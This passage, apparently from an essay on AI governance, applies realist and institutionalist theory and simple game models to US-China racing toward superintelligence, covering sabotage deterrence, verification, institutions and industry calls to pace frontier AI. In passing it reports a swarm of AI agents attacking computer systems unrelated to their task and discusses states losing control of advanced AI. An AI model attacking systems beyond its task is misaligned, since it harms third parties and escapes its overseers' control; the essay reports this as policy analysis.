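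Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to make this threat more predictable. Each government would say which projects it would not tolerate, and would begin with mild sabotage before escalating. Governments would also avoid hardening their data centres in ways that suggest they are preparing to seek dominance, and would gradually add inspections. Unlike nuclear deterrence, the scheme relies on stopping a project early instead of retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts show that states will sabotage a rival's project, but China, unlike Iran, has hundreds of nuclear weapons it could use in response.

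In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates objections he had raised with two RAND colleagues. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence first could block an attack. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity.

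Mazarr and his colleagues also argued that the threat might not deter anyone, because a state that stops its programme loses much the same thing as a state whose programme a rival destroys. Let *W* be what success is worth to the racing state, *q* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *C* the harm the sabotage does beyond the loss of the programme. Continuing is better than stopping if

(1 − *q*)*W* > *qC*.

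If *C* is zero, any chance of success makes continuing worthwhile. If *C* is as large as *W*, the state should stop once sabotage is more likely than not to work. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals can raise *C* in steps, and that protecting a project would use up resources it needs for research. They add that even if a state is determined to race, the scheme would be useful because it would steer that state away from the riskiest methods. But raising *C* far enough to deter a great power may require attacks that it would treat as war.

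Other critics focus on the difficulty of knowing when to strike. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear red line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow a rival's progress than MAIM assumes. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, finds that MAIM does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence. David Abecassis, who wrote it, warned that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond.

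Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years. They also think vague red lines can work, since no rival has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. They say mistakes and surprise attacks are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is their best answer, but a declared policy of sabotage could still make a mistaken attack more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became hard to sabotage by other means, the scheme would depend on threats of missile attack.

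Mazarr's own proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", reverses much of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep up in AI, watch the other closely, and disperse and protect its data centres so that an attack could not succeed. This is close to Jervis's advice to favour defences that don't threaten anyone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends resilience over trying to win the race or slow it.

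Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree mostly about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with uneven progress across fields, so that no single moment gives one country absolute dominance. Fearon, in his chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, also doubts that AGI would let a state safely attack a nuclear rival, because the rival could hide its weapons, use decoys or find other delivery methods, and the attacker could never rehearse the strike. If he is right, governments have much less reason for sabotage or a desperate race. But Karl Mueller points out in the same book that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of losing their nuclear deterrent could still start a war.

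### Restraint out of self-interest

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing to build superintelligence, using the same assumptions as those who want to race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this and care most about survival.

Under those assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack before it was finished. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it kept an enormous project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race, in which case an American victory would be far from certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to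 end in war.

A state that avoided war might still lose control of its AI. AI would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities jumped too fast for rivals to copy, and a jump that fast would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would endanger its owner too. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could use it against their own country's institutions, which Katzke and Futerman think could end American democracy. This last danger may deter rulers less than citizens, because a leader who wanted more power at home might welcome it.

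Nathan Sears argued that realists should expect states to eliminate threats to humanity, because no state can outlive its people. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state may still judge a rival to be the more likely threat. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so a realist would expect it to build.

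The answer changes if inspections reduce the chance of China building to 5 per cent. It also changes if the attempt to build could itself start a ruinous war. If the chance of such a war is a separate 15 per cent, the total risk of building is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5 per cent, and holding back is safer even without a treaty. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a selfish state's choice depends on its estimates of particular risks. In a mathematical model from RAND, the decision to race likewise depends on the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived dangers.

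Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each state would hold back if it believed the other would. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Ferguson draws on history to argue for arms control, comparing the present with the nuclear competition of the late 1950s and early 1960s and calling for a new détente.

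Any such agreement requires states to be able to check on each other. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in their "dead zone" for arms control, but their chapter in Kreps and colleagues suggests that an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies could get around the problem by requiring military systems to carry distinguishing marks or use separate hardware. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, but only about superintelligence, because a project to build it would need data centres large enough for satellites to see and would not yet be part of the economy.

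Katzke and Futerman underestimate how closely such a project could resemble ordinary business. Companies train frontier models to sell them, and Hendrycks and Khoja report that most of these companies plan to automate AI research. Satellites can show that a data centre exists but not what is being trained there. Katzke and Futerman admit that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

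*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, suggests another obstacle to cooperation. It distinguishes latent races, over resources such as chips and talent, from conventional races over usable weapons and existential races, which governments see as struggles for survival. It finds that existential races can encourage cooperation, while latent races are the most closely linked to war. American and Chinese competition over AI has elements of all three but is mainly latent. If so, the two governments are competing for resources without yet feeling the fear for their survival that could make them stop.

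### Are agreements futile if states are selfish?

Each camp starts from selfish states, so selfishness can't explain why their advice differs. The table sets out what else each has to assume.

| Recommendation | Added premise | What would undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win and keep a lead | The lead lasts long enough to become decisive, and the winner can control its AI. | Rivals catch up or attack first, or control fails. |
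| Refuse arms control and deny inputs | China would cheat without detection, and denial slows it for long enough to matter. | Monitors can detect large violations, or China soon makes its own inputs. |
| Deter by sabotage | Each state can recognise a dangerous project and stop it without starting a major war. | Projects are hidden or well protected, or progress has no clear threshold. |
| Build resilience | Superintelligence arrives gradually. | One state makes a sudden leap. |
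| Agree on restraint | Building is more dangerous than trusting a monitored rival, and governments believe it. | Control proves easy, or small projects can succeed in secret. |

Selfish states will reject an agreement that leaves them worse off than they would be without one. Whether a particular AI agreement would leave them worse off depends on the technology, the terms and what happens if talks fail. Coe and Vaynman traced the rarity of arms control to the risks of inspection rather than to selfishness. A realist who argues that AI agreements are futile therefore has to show that adequate monitoring is impossible or would reveal too much, that the parties can't agree on terms, or that one of them has good reason to expect to win outright.

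Dodge and Hochberg argue for the first of these. Their case is strong for a treaty covering military AI in general, but weaker for a limit on the few largest training projects or for a promise between states to warn each other of accidents, which requires little inspection. Katzke and Futerman have to show more than that a race is dangerous, because a government may agree that losing control of AI would be catastrophic and still think its own engineers can prevent it.

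## What liberal institutionalism implies for governing AI

Katzke and Futerman's argument for restraint works only if governments believe that holding back is safer than racing. Institutionalists also assume that governments are selfish, but think institutions can change what governments believe about one another. For instance, inspections could convince a government that if it held back, its rival would be unlikely to build superintelligence.

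### What institutionalists should expect

Cooperation on AI should begin where the leading states already want the same thing. Neither the United States nor China gains if terrorists use a model to design a pathogen, or if one army mistakes the other's malfunctioning software for an attack. Realists also expect agreements on such matters, so the American-Chinese incident channel does little to show which school is right. Institutionalists expect further agreements to follow, because each year a partner keeps a minor promise is evidence that it would keep a major one.

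In the stag hunt where cooperating alone meant losing a war, a state had to be about 85 per cent sure of its partner. Suppose it is only 50 per cent sure when the two sign a minor agreement on reporting accidents. Trustworthy governments always keep the agreement, and untrustworthy ones keep it in half of all years. After one year without a breach, the chance that the partner is trustworthy rises to 67 per cent, after two years to 80 per cent and after three to 89 per cent, which is enough for the riskier deal. But an untrustworthy government may behave well while it waits for a chance to gain more by cheating. If it keeps the minor agreement in 90 per cent of years, the other state needs 17 years without a breach to become 85 per cent sure.

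Governments that expect superintelligence soon do not have 17 years. They may also see its arrival as the last round of the game, after which the winner no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Early agreements would therefore need terms that a hostile government would lose a lot by keeping, as Glaser recommended. Repetition has more time to produce cooperation if Mazarr is right that AI will advance in many small steps.

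Bodies that gather information should form before bodies that punish, because they require less of their members and because nobody can punish a violation without knowing about it. But the information-gathering bodies may not be the most effective, given what Hoffman and his colleagues found about enforcement.

Liberal institutionalists also expect rules to outlast the balance of power under which states wrote them. This gives a leading state a selfish reason to build institutions early. G. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that the winners of major wars have sometimes accepted limits on their power to lock in an order that would still favour them once their lead had shrunk. That reason is weak for a government that expects to stay ahead.

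Institutionalists would be wrong about AI if the United States and China exchanged reliable incident reports for years and still faced shared dangers, but cooperated no further. They would also be wrong if AI rules collapsed whenever the state that sponsored them lost its lead.

### Matching institutions to problems

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a survey by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos that sorted 47 proposals for AI institutions into seven types. Many proposals are modelled on a familiar organisation, but Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that their supporters have seldom examined these comparisons in detail. It helps to ask which obstacle to cooperation each institution would remove.

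| Obstacle | Proposed institution | Usual model | Main difficulty with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments disagree about the danger | Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Companies hold much of the evidence |
| National rules are incompatible | Common standards and tests | International Civil Aviation Organization | Each power prefers its own standard |
| States fear cheating | Inspectorate | International Atomic Energy Agency | The strongest states would have to admit inspectors |
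| States leave the costs to others | Club with trade penalties | Montreal Protocol | The leading states are hard to punish |
| States disagree over who gains | Benefits in return for restraint | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Sharing may spread dangerous capabilities |

A scientific panel could help most in a stag hunt. If two governments both think a race is dangerous but neither knows the other agrees, each may keep racing. A report that both have approved would make their agreement public. The United Nations now has a panel of this kind for AI. But outside researchers depend heavily on what AI companies disclose, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information about emerging safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).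 Even good information doesn't guarantee action. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and global emissions kept rising for decades.

Common standards solve a different problem. Suppose each of two countries gets 3 if both use its test for AI models, 2 if both use the other country's test, and 0 if they use different tests. Once they settle on a test, neither gains by abandoning it, so they need no inspectors. They may still quarrel over which test to choose, as Krasner would expect. The Carnegie Endowment describes the American approach to digital rules as market-driven, the European as rights-driven and the Chinese as state-driven.

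Some safety standards also tempt companies to cheat. A shared format for incident reports saves everyone trouble, but a rule that companies must test a model for three months gives each of them a reason to skip the test while its competitors wait. A rule like that calls for an international inspection body. OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed one for superintelligence in 2023, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea.

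The International Atomic Energy Agency is an imperfect model for an AI agency because the five recognised nuclear powers accept its inspections only voluntarily. An AI agency built the same way could restrain smaller countries without restraining the United States or China. To restrain those two, it would need inspections more like those under the INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted because the other did.

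A club can discourage free riding if its members buy AI services only from countries that follow its safety rules. Suppose the rules cost a country 10 and its neighbours will follow them anyway. Without a penalty, the country does best to stay out. If access to the club's market is worth 15, it joins. If it has a huge market at home and access is worth only 5, it still stays out. The penalty is therefore likely to work on middle-sized economies and to fail on the United States or China, unless one of them leads the club and the other depends on its members.

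The United States already leads a coalition called Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply chain for advanced technology. The coalition has some of the leverage that such a club would need, but its purpose is different. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes it as an exchange of economic benefits between governments that no longer rely on shared values. The think tank also mentions the AI scholar Anton Leicht's view that such deals may eventually support a stronger coalition than shared values did.

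Sharing benefits can bring in countries that have no frontier AI and care more about access than about limits. Dodge and Hochberg fear that sharing will spread know-how, as nuclear assistance sometimes did. Suppliers can control AI more easily than reactors, because they can let another country use a model over the internet without handing over its weights, and can cut off access if that country breaks the terms. But this power to cut off access makes the offer less attractive to governments that worry about dependence.

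The obvious trade between the two leaders, the United States and China, would be American chips for verified limits on AI in China. The chips would also strengthen China, so the deal would need either strict monitoring of how China used them or an American government with a low k, Grieco's term for sensitivity to a rival's gains.

### Many bodies instead of one

Since these problems differ, one organisation is unlikely to solve them all. The Carnegie Endowment expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and purposes and no central authority. Keohane and David Victor described climate governance in similar terms in 2011. Climate governance includes treaties, scientific assessments, funds, development banks and small groups of large economies.

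The arrangement lets governments make progress on one problem while they are stuck on another, without requiring a treaty for everything. They can open a standards body to everyone and keep a discussion of military AI among the few states that matter. The Carnegie Endowment also warns that the bodies may duplicate or contradict one another, and that a dissatisfied state can turn to a friendlier forum or create a rival one. It cites cyberspace, where discord among the major powers left the rules badly fragmented. China's proposal for its own World AI Cooperation Organization could become either another useful part of the complex or the start of the separate Chinese order that Mearsheimer predicts.

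Natorski's study, which covers the period to mid-2025, finds many forums but few binding commitments. Companies and campaigners take part in the discussions, but governments still set the agenda and decide what to accept and how to carry it out. Only a few states are continuously active in the most important efforts. AI governance so far resembles the early stage that institutionalists predict, but it would also look much like this if it never developed further.

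### Doubts among supporters of cooperation

Chatham House wants governments to cooperate on AI but considers "proactive, coordinated governance unlikely". It suggests that a durable system may emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly more politically damaging than coordinating.

Its first reason is the rivalry between the two leading states. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so in Chatham House's view it has no incentive to restrain them by treaty. China cannot accept outside access to its companies' model weights and training processes, which verification might require. Other governments are reluctant to press either country because they want investment and access to the technology.

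International organisations are too weak to fill the gap in AI governance. Most cannot enforce rules on powerful states, and because the UN seeks consensus, its agreements tend to contain only what the least willing member will accept. The American withdrawal from the WHO and the climate agreements has weakened international organisations further.

Governments also know less than the companies they would regulate. Britain set up its AI safety institute in 2023 with £100 million for two years. Chatham House says the major laboratories spend more than that in a week. Regulators often have to rely on what developers report about themselves. Finally, governments and citizens increasingly disagree about which evidence to believe, so even a clear warning may not persuade enough of them.

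Fearon's bargaining model helps explain why a crisis might matter. With the earlier discount rate of 10 per cent, if each state loses only 0.5 a year by having no agreement, the average wait for an agreement is ten years. If a disaster raises that loss to 5, the average wait falls to one year. Because governments act on the losses they perceive, institutionalists can answer that a scientific panel or a shared record of accidents could raise the loss they perceive from delay before a disaster happens.

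Liberal institutionalists can also point out that governments make better use of a crisis they have prepared for. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They had been negotiating over tests since 1958, and their scientists had already studied how to detect them. COVID-19, by contrast, killed millions, and the Pandemic Agreement is still not open for signature. A crisis evidently isn't enough on its own, and an AI crisis might also destroy trust if each side blamed the other for it.

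Chatham House's point about American incentives is also open to question. If the United States regulates its companies, those companies will want foreign competitors to bear the same costs, as DuPont did with CFCs. Domestic rules can therefore create demand for international ones, but only after a government has decided to regulate.

J.P. Singh, who leads a team at George Mason University, is more hopeful. In *AI's shadow global governance*, published in Arab News, he describes a computer analysis of the AI strategies that more than 70 countries have published since 2016. European Union countries formed a cluster focused on balancing competitiveness with ethical and social concerns, and Latin American countries formed one focused on building on existing digital infrastructure. Spain had links to both. Singh takes this as a sign that governments are learning from one another and that something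 like global cooperation is already under way.

Governments may write similar documents because they face similar problems, so the similarity is weak evidence of cooperation in Keohane's sense. Neither the United States nor China clustered with any other country. The analysis may show that rules are spreading among countries that cannot build frontier AI, while the two that can are each taking a separate approach.

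### Pressure from inside the leading states

If governments' aims come from domestic politics, as Moravcsik argues, pressure at home may also lead them to cooperate. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

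The statement describes a collective action problem in which every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed it partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge could be enough for cooperation in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma each company could agree with the statement and still race, so the tools for checking compliance matter.

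Pressure increased in September, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly and accused both Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Four days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

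Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and that companies in democracies coordinate their safety standards and pace of development. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his call. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers were more divided.

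The White House responded on 29 September with a one-page voluntary accord signed by six companies. President Trump called it "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies were now taking responsibility for safety.

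Amodei returned to Congress with a more detailed plan at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks for laws covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI's role in building its successors, and the overall pace of progress. One provision would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. The government could also block training or release. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to get ahead.

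On the same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. The cost of audits and evaluators is largely fixed. If it came to $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue and half at one with $40 million. Exempting small developers would reduce the problem, but VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

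Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company has the same reason to favor a freeze as a leading state does. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would most disadvantage the company whose newest model was best at building the next one. But a selfish motive doesn't make a rule harmful. DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs, and the replacement still protected the ozone layer.

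Anthropic has also taken some steps alone, including admitting evaluators and delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Amodei attributes part of this to reputation. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in adopting it. Keohane expects reputation to discipline egoists in this way, though the evidence here is Amodei's own account.

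### Two readings of the same autumn

A realist can point to Trump's response to this advice. In his speech to the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Four days later he explained why he did not want to cooperate with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position even with Xi's. Realists would expect that contrast, since the state that is behind has more to gain from a slowdown. Even Amodei wants to keep the export controls on chips.

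But Trump gave other reasons too. He compared fears of AI to "hoaxes" such as climate change, and KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports his concern for American businesses. A president who shared Amodei's view of the danger might have chosen differently with the same lead over China. To that extent, the refusal reflects Trump's beliefs and allies as well as the country's position among other states.

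Institutionalists can reply that the companies are asking for common rules, reliable information and assurance that others will comply, which is what the theory says egoists will want once they see that they can't safely slow down alone. The White House also agreed to the incident channel with China the same month it refused broader cooperation. The difficulty for institutionalists is that the government has to supply the institution the companies want. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the AI leaders as a political liability, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

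Haas's work suggests why experts have had so little influence so far. Trump seems sure of what to do, and many of the experts work for the companies they want the government to regulate. Persuasion can also take a long time. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, 13 years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

The language of the debate may also matter. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays, disputes the description of AI as a contest that only one country can win. If leaders mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma, they will race even though each would prefer to hold back. But changing the description would do nothing if the temptation to get ahead is real.

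### Middle powers as brokers

Countries that can't lead in AI may still be able to help the leading powers trust each other. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have real technical ability and ties to both Washington and Beijing. Even developers do not fully understand how their models work, so governments increasingly judge AI by audits, certificates and disclosure procedures. Tran argues that whoever runs these procedures credibly gains influence, especially when the great powers cannot verify each other's claims.

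Tran finds that these countries delay commitments to keep their options open, side with different powers on different issues, and translate between competing sets of rules. Only translating between rules directly helps the great powers cooperate. The other two are mainly ways for a weaker state to protect itself, which a realist would call hedging.

A broker could ease the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. If Singaporean inspectors examined a Chinese data centre and told the United States only whether it complied with a limit, China would reveal less than it would to American inspectors. Algeria played a similar role in 1981, when Iran released its American hostages. Iran and the United States did not trust each other to act first, so an account in the name of Algeria's central bank held Iranian money until Algeria certified that the hostages had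 left.

Certifying an AI limit would require rare expertise and access to closely guarded secrets, whereas anyone could confirm that the hostages had left. Both powers would also have to believe that the broker's staff were not spying for the other. Beijing might doubt South Korea's neutrality, for example, because South Korea relies on American military protection. Another obstacle, according to Chatham House, is that middle powers have become less willing to pursue strict rules because they fear losing access to frontier technology.

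Middle powers can also use their markets to influence foreign AI companies. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, even though few of them are European. Chatham House stresses that the code is non-binding and vulnerable to political pressure, and that other countries have not copied the EU's AI rules as the EU had hoped. The code can still influence how American companies document and test the models they sell in Europe, but it gives neither the United States nor China any assurance about the models the other keeps for its own use.

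## What kind of cooperation problem AI poses

The assurance that the United States and China need about each other's private models depends on which game they are playing. Confidence that a rival will hold back sustains restraint in a stag hunt, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Which game they are playing depends on what a lead in AI is worth and how dangerous it is to pursue one, so a theory of how states behave can't settle the question.

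### One pair of states, several games

Suppose two states each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back and 3 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If either or both race, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe that lowers both states' payoffs by 20. The numbers are invented, but many others would give the same pattern.

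The danger lowers both states' expected payoffs by 20*p* if either one races. If its rival restrains, a state gets 4 by restraining and 10 − 20*p* by racing, so racing is better only if *p* is below 0.3. If its rival races, a state gets 3 − 20*p* by racing and −20*p* by restraining, so racing is better by 3 whatever the value of *p*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 0.3 and a stag hunt when *p* is above 0.3.

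Two states racing may be more dangerous than one, since either could lose control of its AI. Suppose a second racer doubles the probability of catastrophe from *p* to 2*p*. Joining a race then brings a benefit of 3 and an extra expected loss of 20*p*, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is below 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.3 the game is chicken, in which each state prefers to race if the other holds back but to hold back if the other races. Above 0.3, each state does best to hold back whatever the other does.

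| Expected payoff to one state | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | −2 | −4 | −8 |
| Both race, same danger | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Both race, double danger | −1 | −5 | −13 |
| Game if the danger stays the same | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| Game if the danger doubles | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Restraint is always best |

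A government that raises its estimate of *p* from 0.2 to 0.4 may stop racing even though its goals have not changed. The marine scientists Haas studied changed Algerian policy in much the same way.

But one government's change of mind may achieve little. Suppose the United States thinks *p* is 0.1, China thinks it is 0.4, and a second racer adds no danger. The United States races whatever China does. China would prefer that both restrain, but it expects −5 from racing and −8 from restraining alone, so it races too. If a second racer doubles the danger, China restrains and the United States races alone. The less worried state then benefits from the other's caution, which gives both a reason to play down the danger in public.

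Even if both governments put *p* above 0.3, they still need to trust each other. In the stag hunt, restraint is the better choice only if a state thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is above

3/(20*p* − 3).

The required chance is 75 per cent if *p* is 0.35, 60 per cent if *p* is 0.4 and 33 per cent if *p* is 0.6. Inspections therefore need to be most effective when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint attractive.

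When *p* is below 0.3, repeated dealings can still sustain restraint if each state can see what the other did in earlier rounds. With these payoffs, the earlier formula for the discount factor gives δ ≥ (6 − 20*p*)/7, if a second racer adds no danger. The minimum patience, δ, falls from 0.86 when *p* is 0 to 0.57 when it is 0.1 and 0.29 when it is 0.2. A growing danger can therefore help institutions sustain restraint well before it turns the game into a stag hunt, unless one state expects to win outright and end the game.

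### What the published models assume

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found a similar switch between games. In their model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI. The first to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*, and if either country accelerates at the expense of safety, both bear a cost *c*. A country that stays careful while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, below one half, of being first. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff, before the cost, by

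(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the shared cost *c* and a stag hunt if it is smaller. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2, so the game becomes a stag hunt when *c* rises above 2.

They also consider a case in which AGI arrives at an unknown date and AI brings smaller returns until then. In the same example with *c* at 1, if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, mutual restraint is stable as long as a careful country earns at least 0.11 a year more than it would by accelerating. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 1 more. Restraint that governments can sustain while AGI seems distant may therefore break down as they come to expect it soon.

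A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, measures outcomes against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If winning has a value of *W* and catastrophe a value of −*D*, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes *W*/(*W* + *D*). For a government that considers catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, this threshold is 10 per cent. The post is correct that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival, but that does affect how much trust a state needs. In the stag hunt above with *p* at 0.4, if restraining alone lowered a state's payoff by another 10, the state would have to be 87 per cent sure that its rival would also restrain itself, instead of 60 per cent.

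Tan (2025) is much more pessimistic in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which assumes that the race is already under way, that the winner takes nearly everything and that a catastrophe would ruin both sides equally. Under these assumptions, a state that waits risks both defeat and harm from its rival's mistakes. The harm from a catastrophe counts equally against waiting and deploying, so it doesn't affect the state's choice, and the prospect of a larger catastrophe does nothing to slow the race. Tan likewise expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, because they leave the prize intact.

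The same cancellation occurs in the invented game when the rival races and a second racer adds no danger. It disappears if only a state that races suffers the catastrophe. Holding back while the rival races then brings 0 instead of −20*p*, so a state holds back once *p* passes 0.15, even if its rival doesn't. Shared danger gives each state a reason to want the other to hold back, but a state has more reason to hold back itself when the danger falls only on those that race. This is why Tan recommends making developers liable for the harm they cause, along with sharing the winner's prize.

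Competition within a country can have similar effects. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number, the companies race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. A government might therefore reduce the danger by changing the structure of its own industry, without waiting for a treaty.

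Tan's conclusion also changes if the leader's restraint reduces the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the fastest possible pace of AI development. Danger arises only when the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety research, so the leader can remove it by pausing, at least until its rival catches up.

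Each company's profit rises at a rate α as its own capability grows and falls at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability grows. Let λ be the effective rate of disaster if both keep racing.

| Danger from racing | What can last |
| --- | --- |
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing in step with safety |
| λ between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | Either racing or pacing |
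| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety moves at half the speed of unrestrained AI development, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety moves at nine-tenths of that speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because companies that wait for safety lose less growth. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, although they model profit-maximising companies. A government that fears conquest may be less willing than such a company to let a rival catch up.

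Safety research can make catastrophe more likely, because safer technology can lead states to take risks they had been avoiding. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) call this risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In the invented game, two states that trust each other both show restraint when *p* is 0.4. If a discovery halves *p* to 0.2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and both may race. The chance of catastrophe then rises from zero to 20 per cent, or to 40 per cent if a second racer doubles it.

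### When information or a close race is dangerous

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know more about their rivals' capabilities.

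That result partly reflects an assumption that the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If one state's performance is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−*md*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, the chance is 62 per cent if *m* is 1 and over 99 per cent if *m* is 10.

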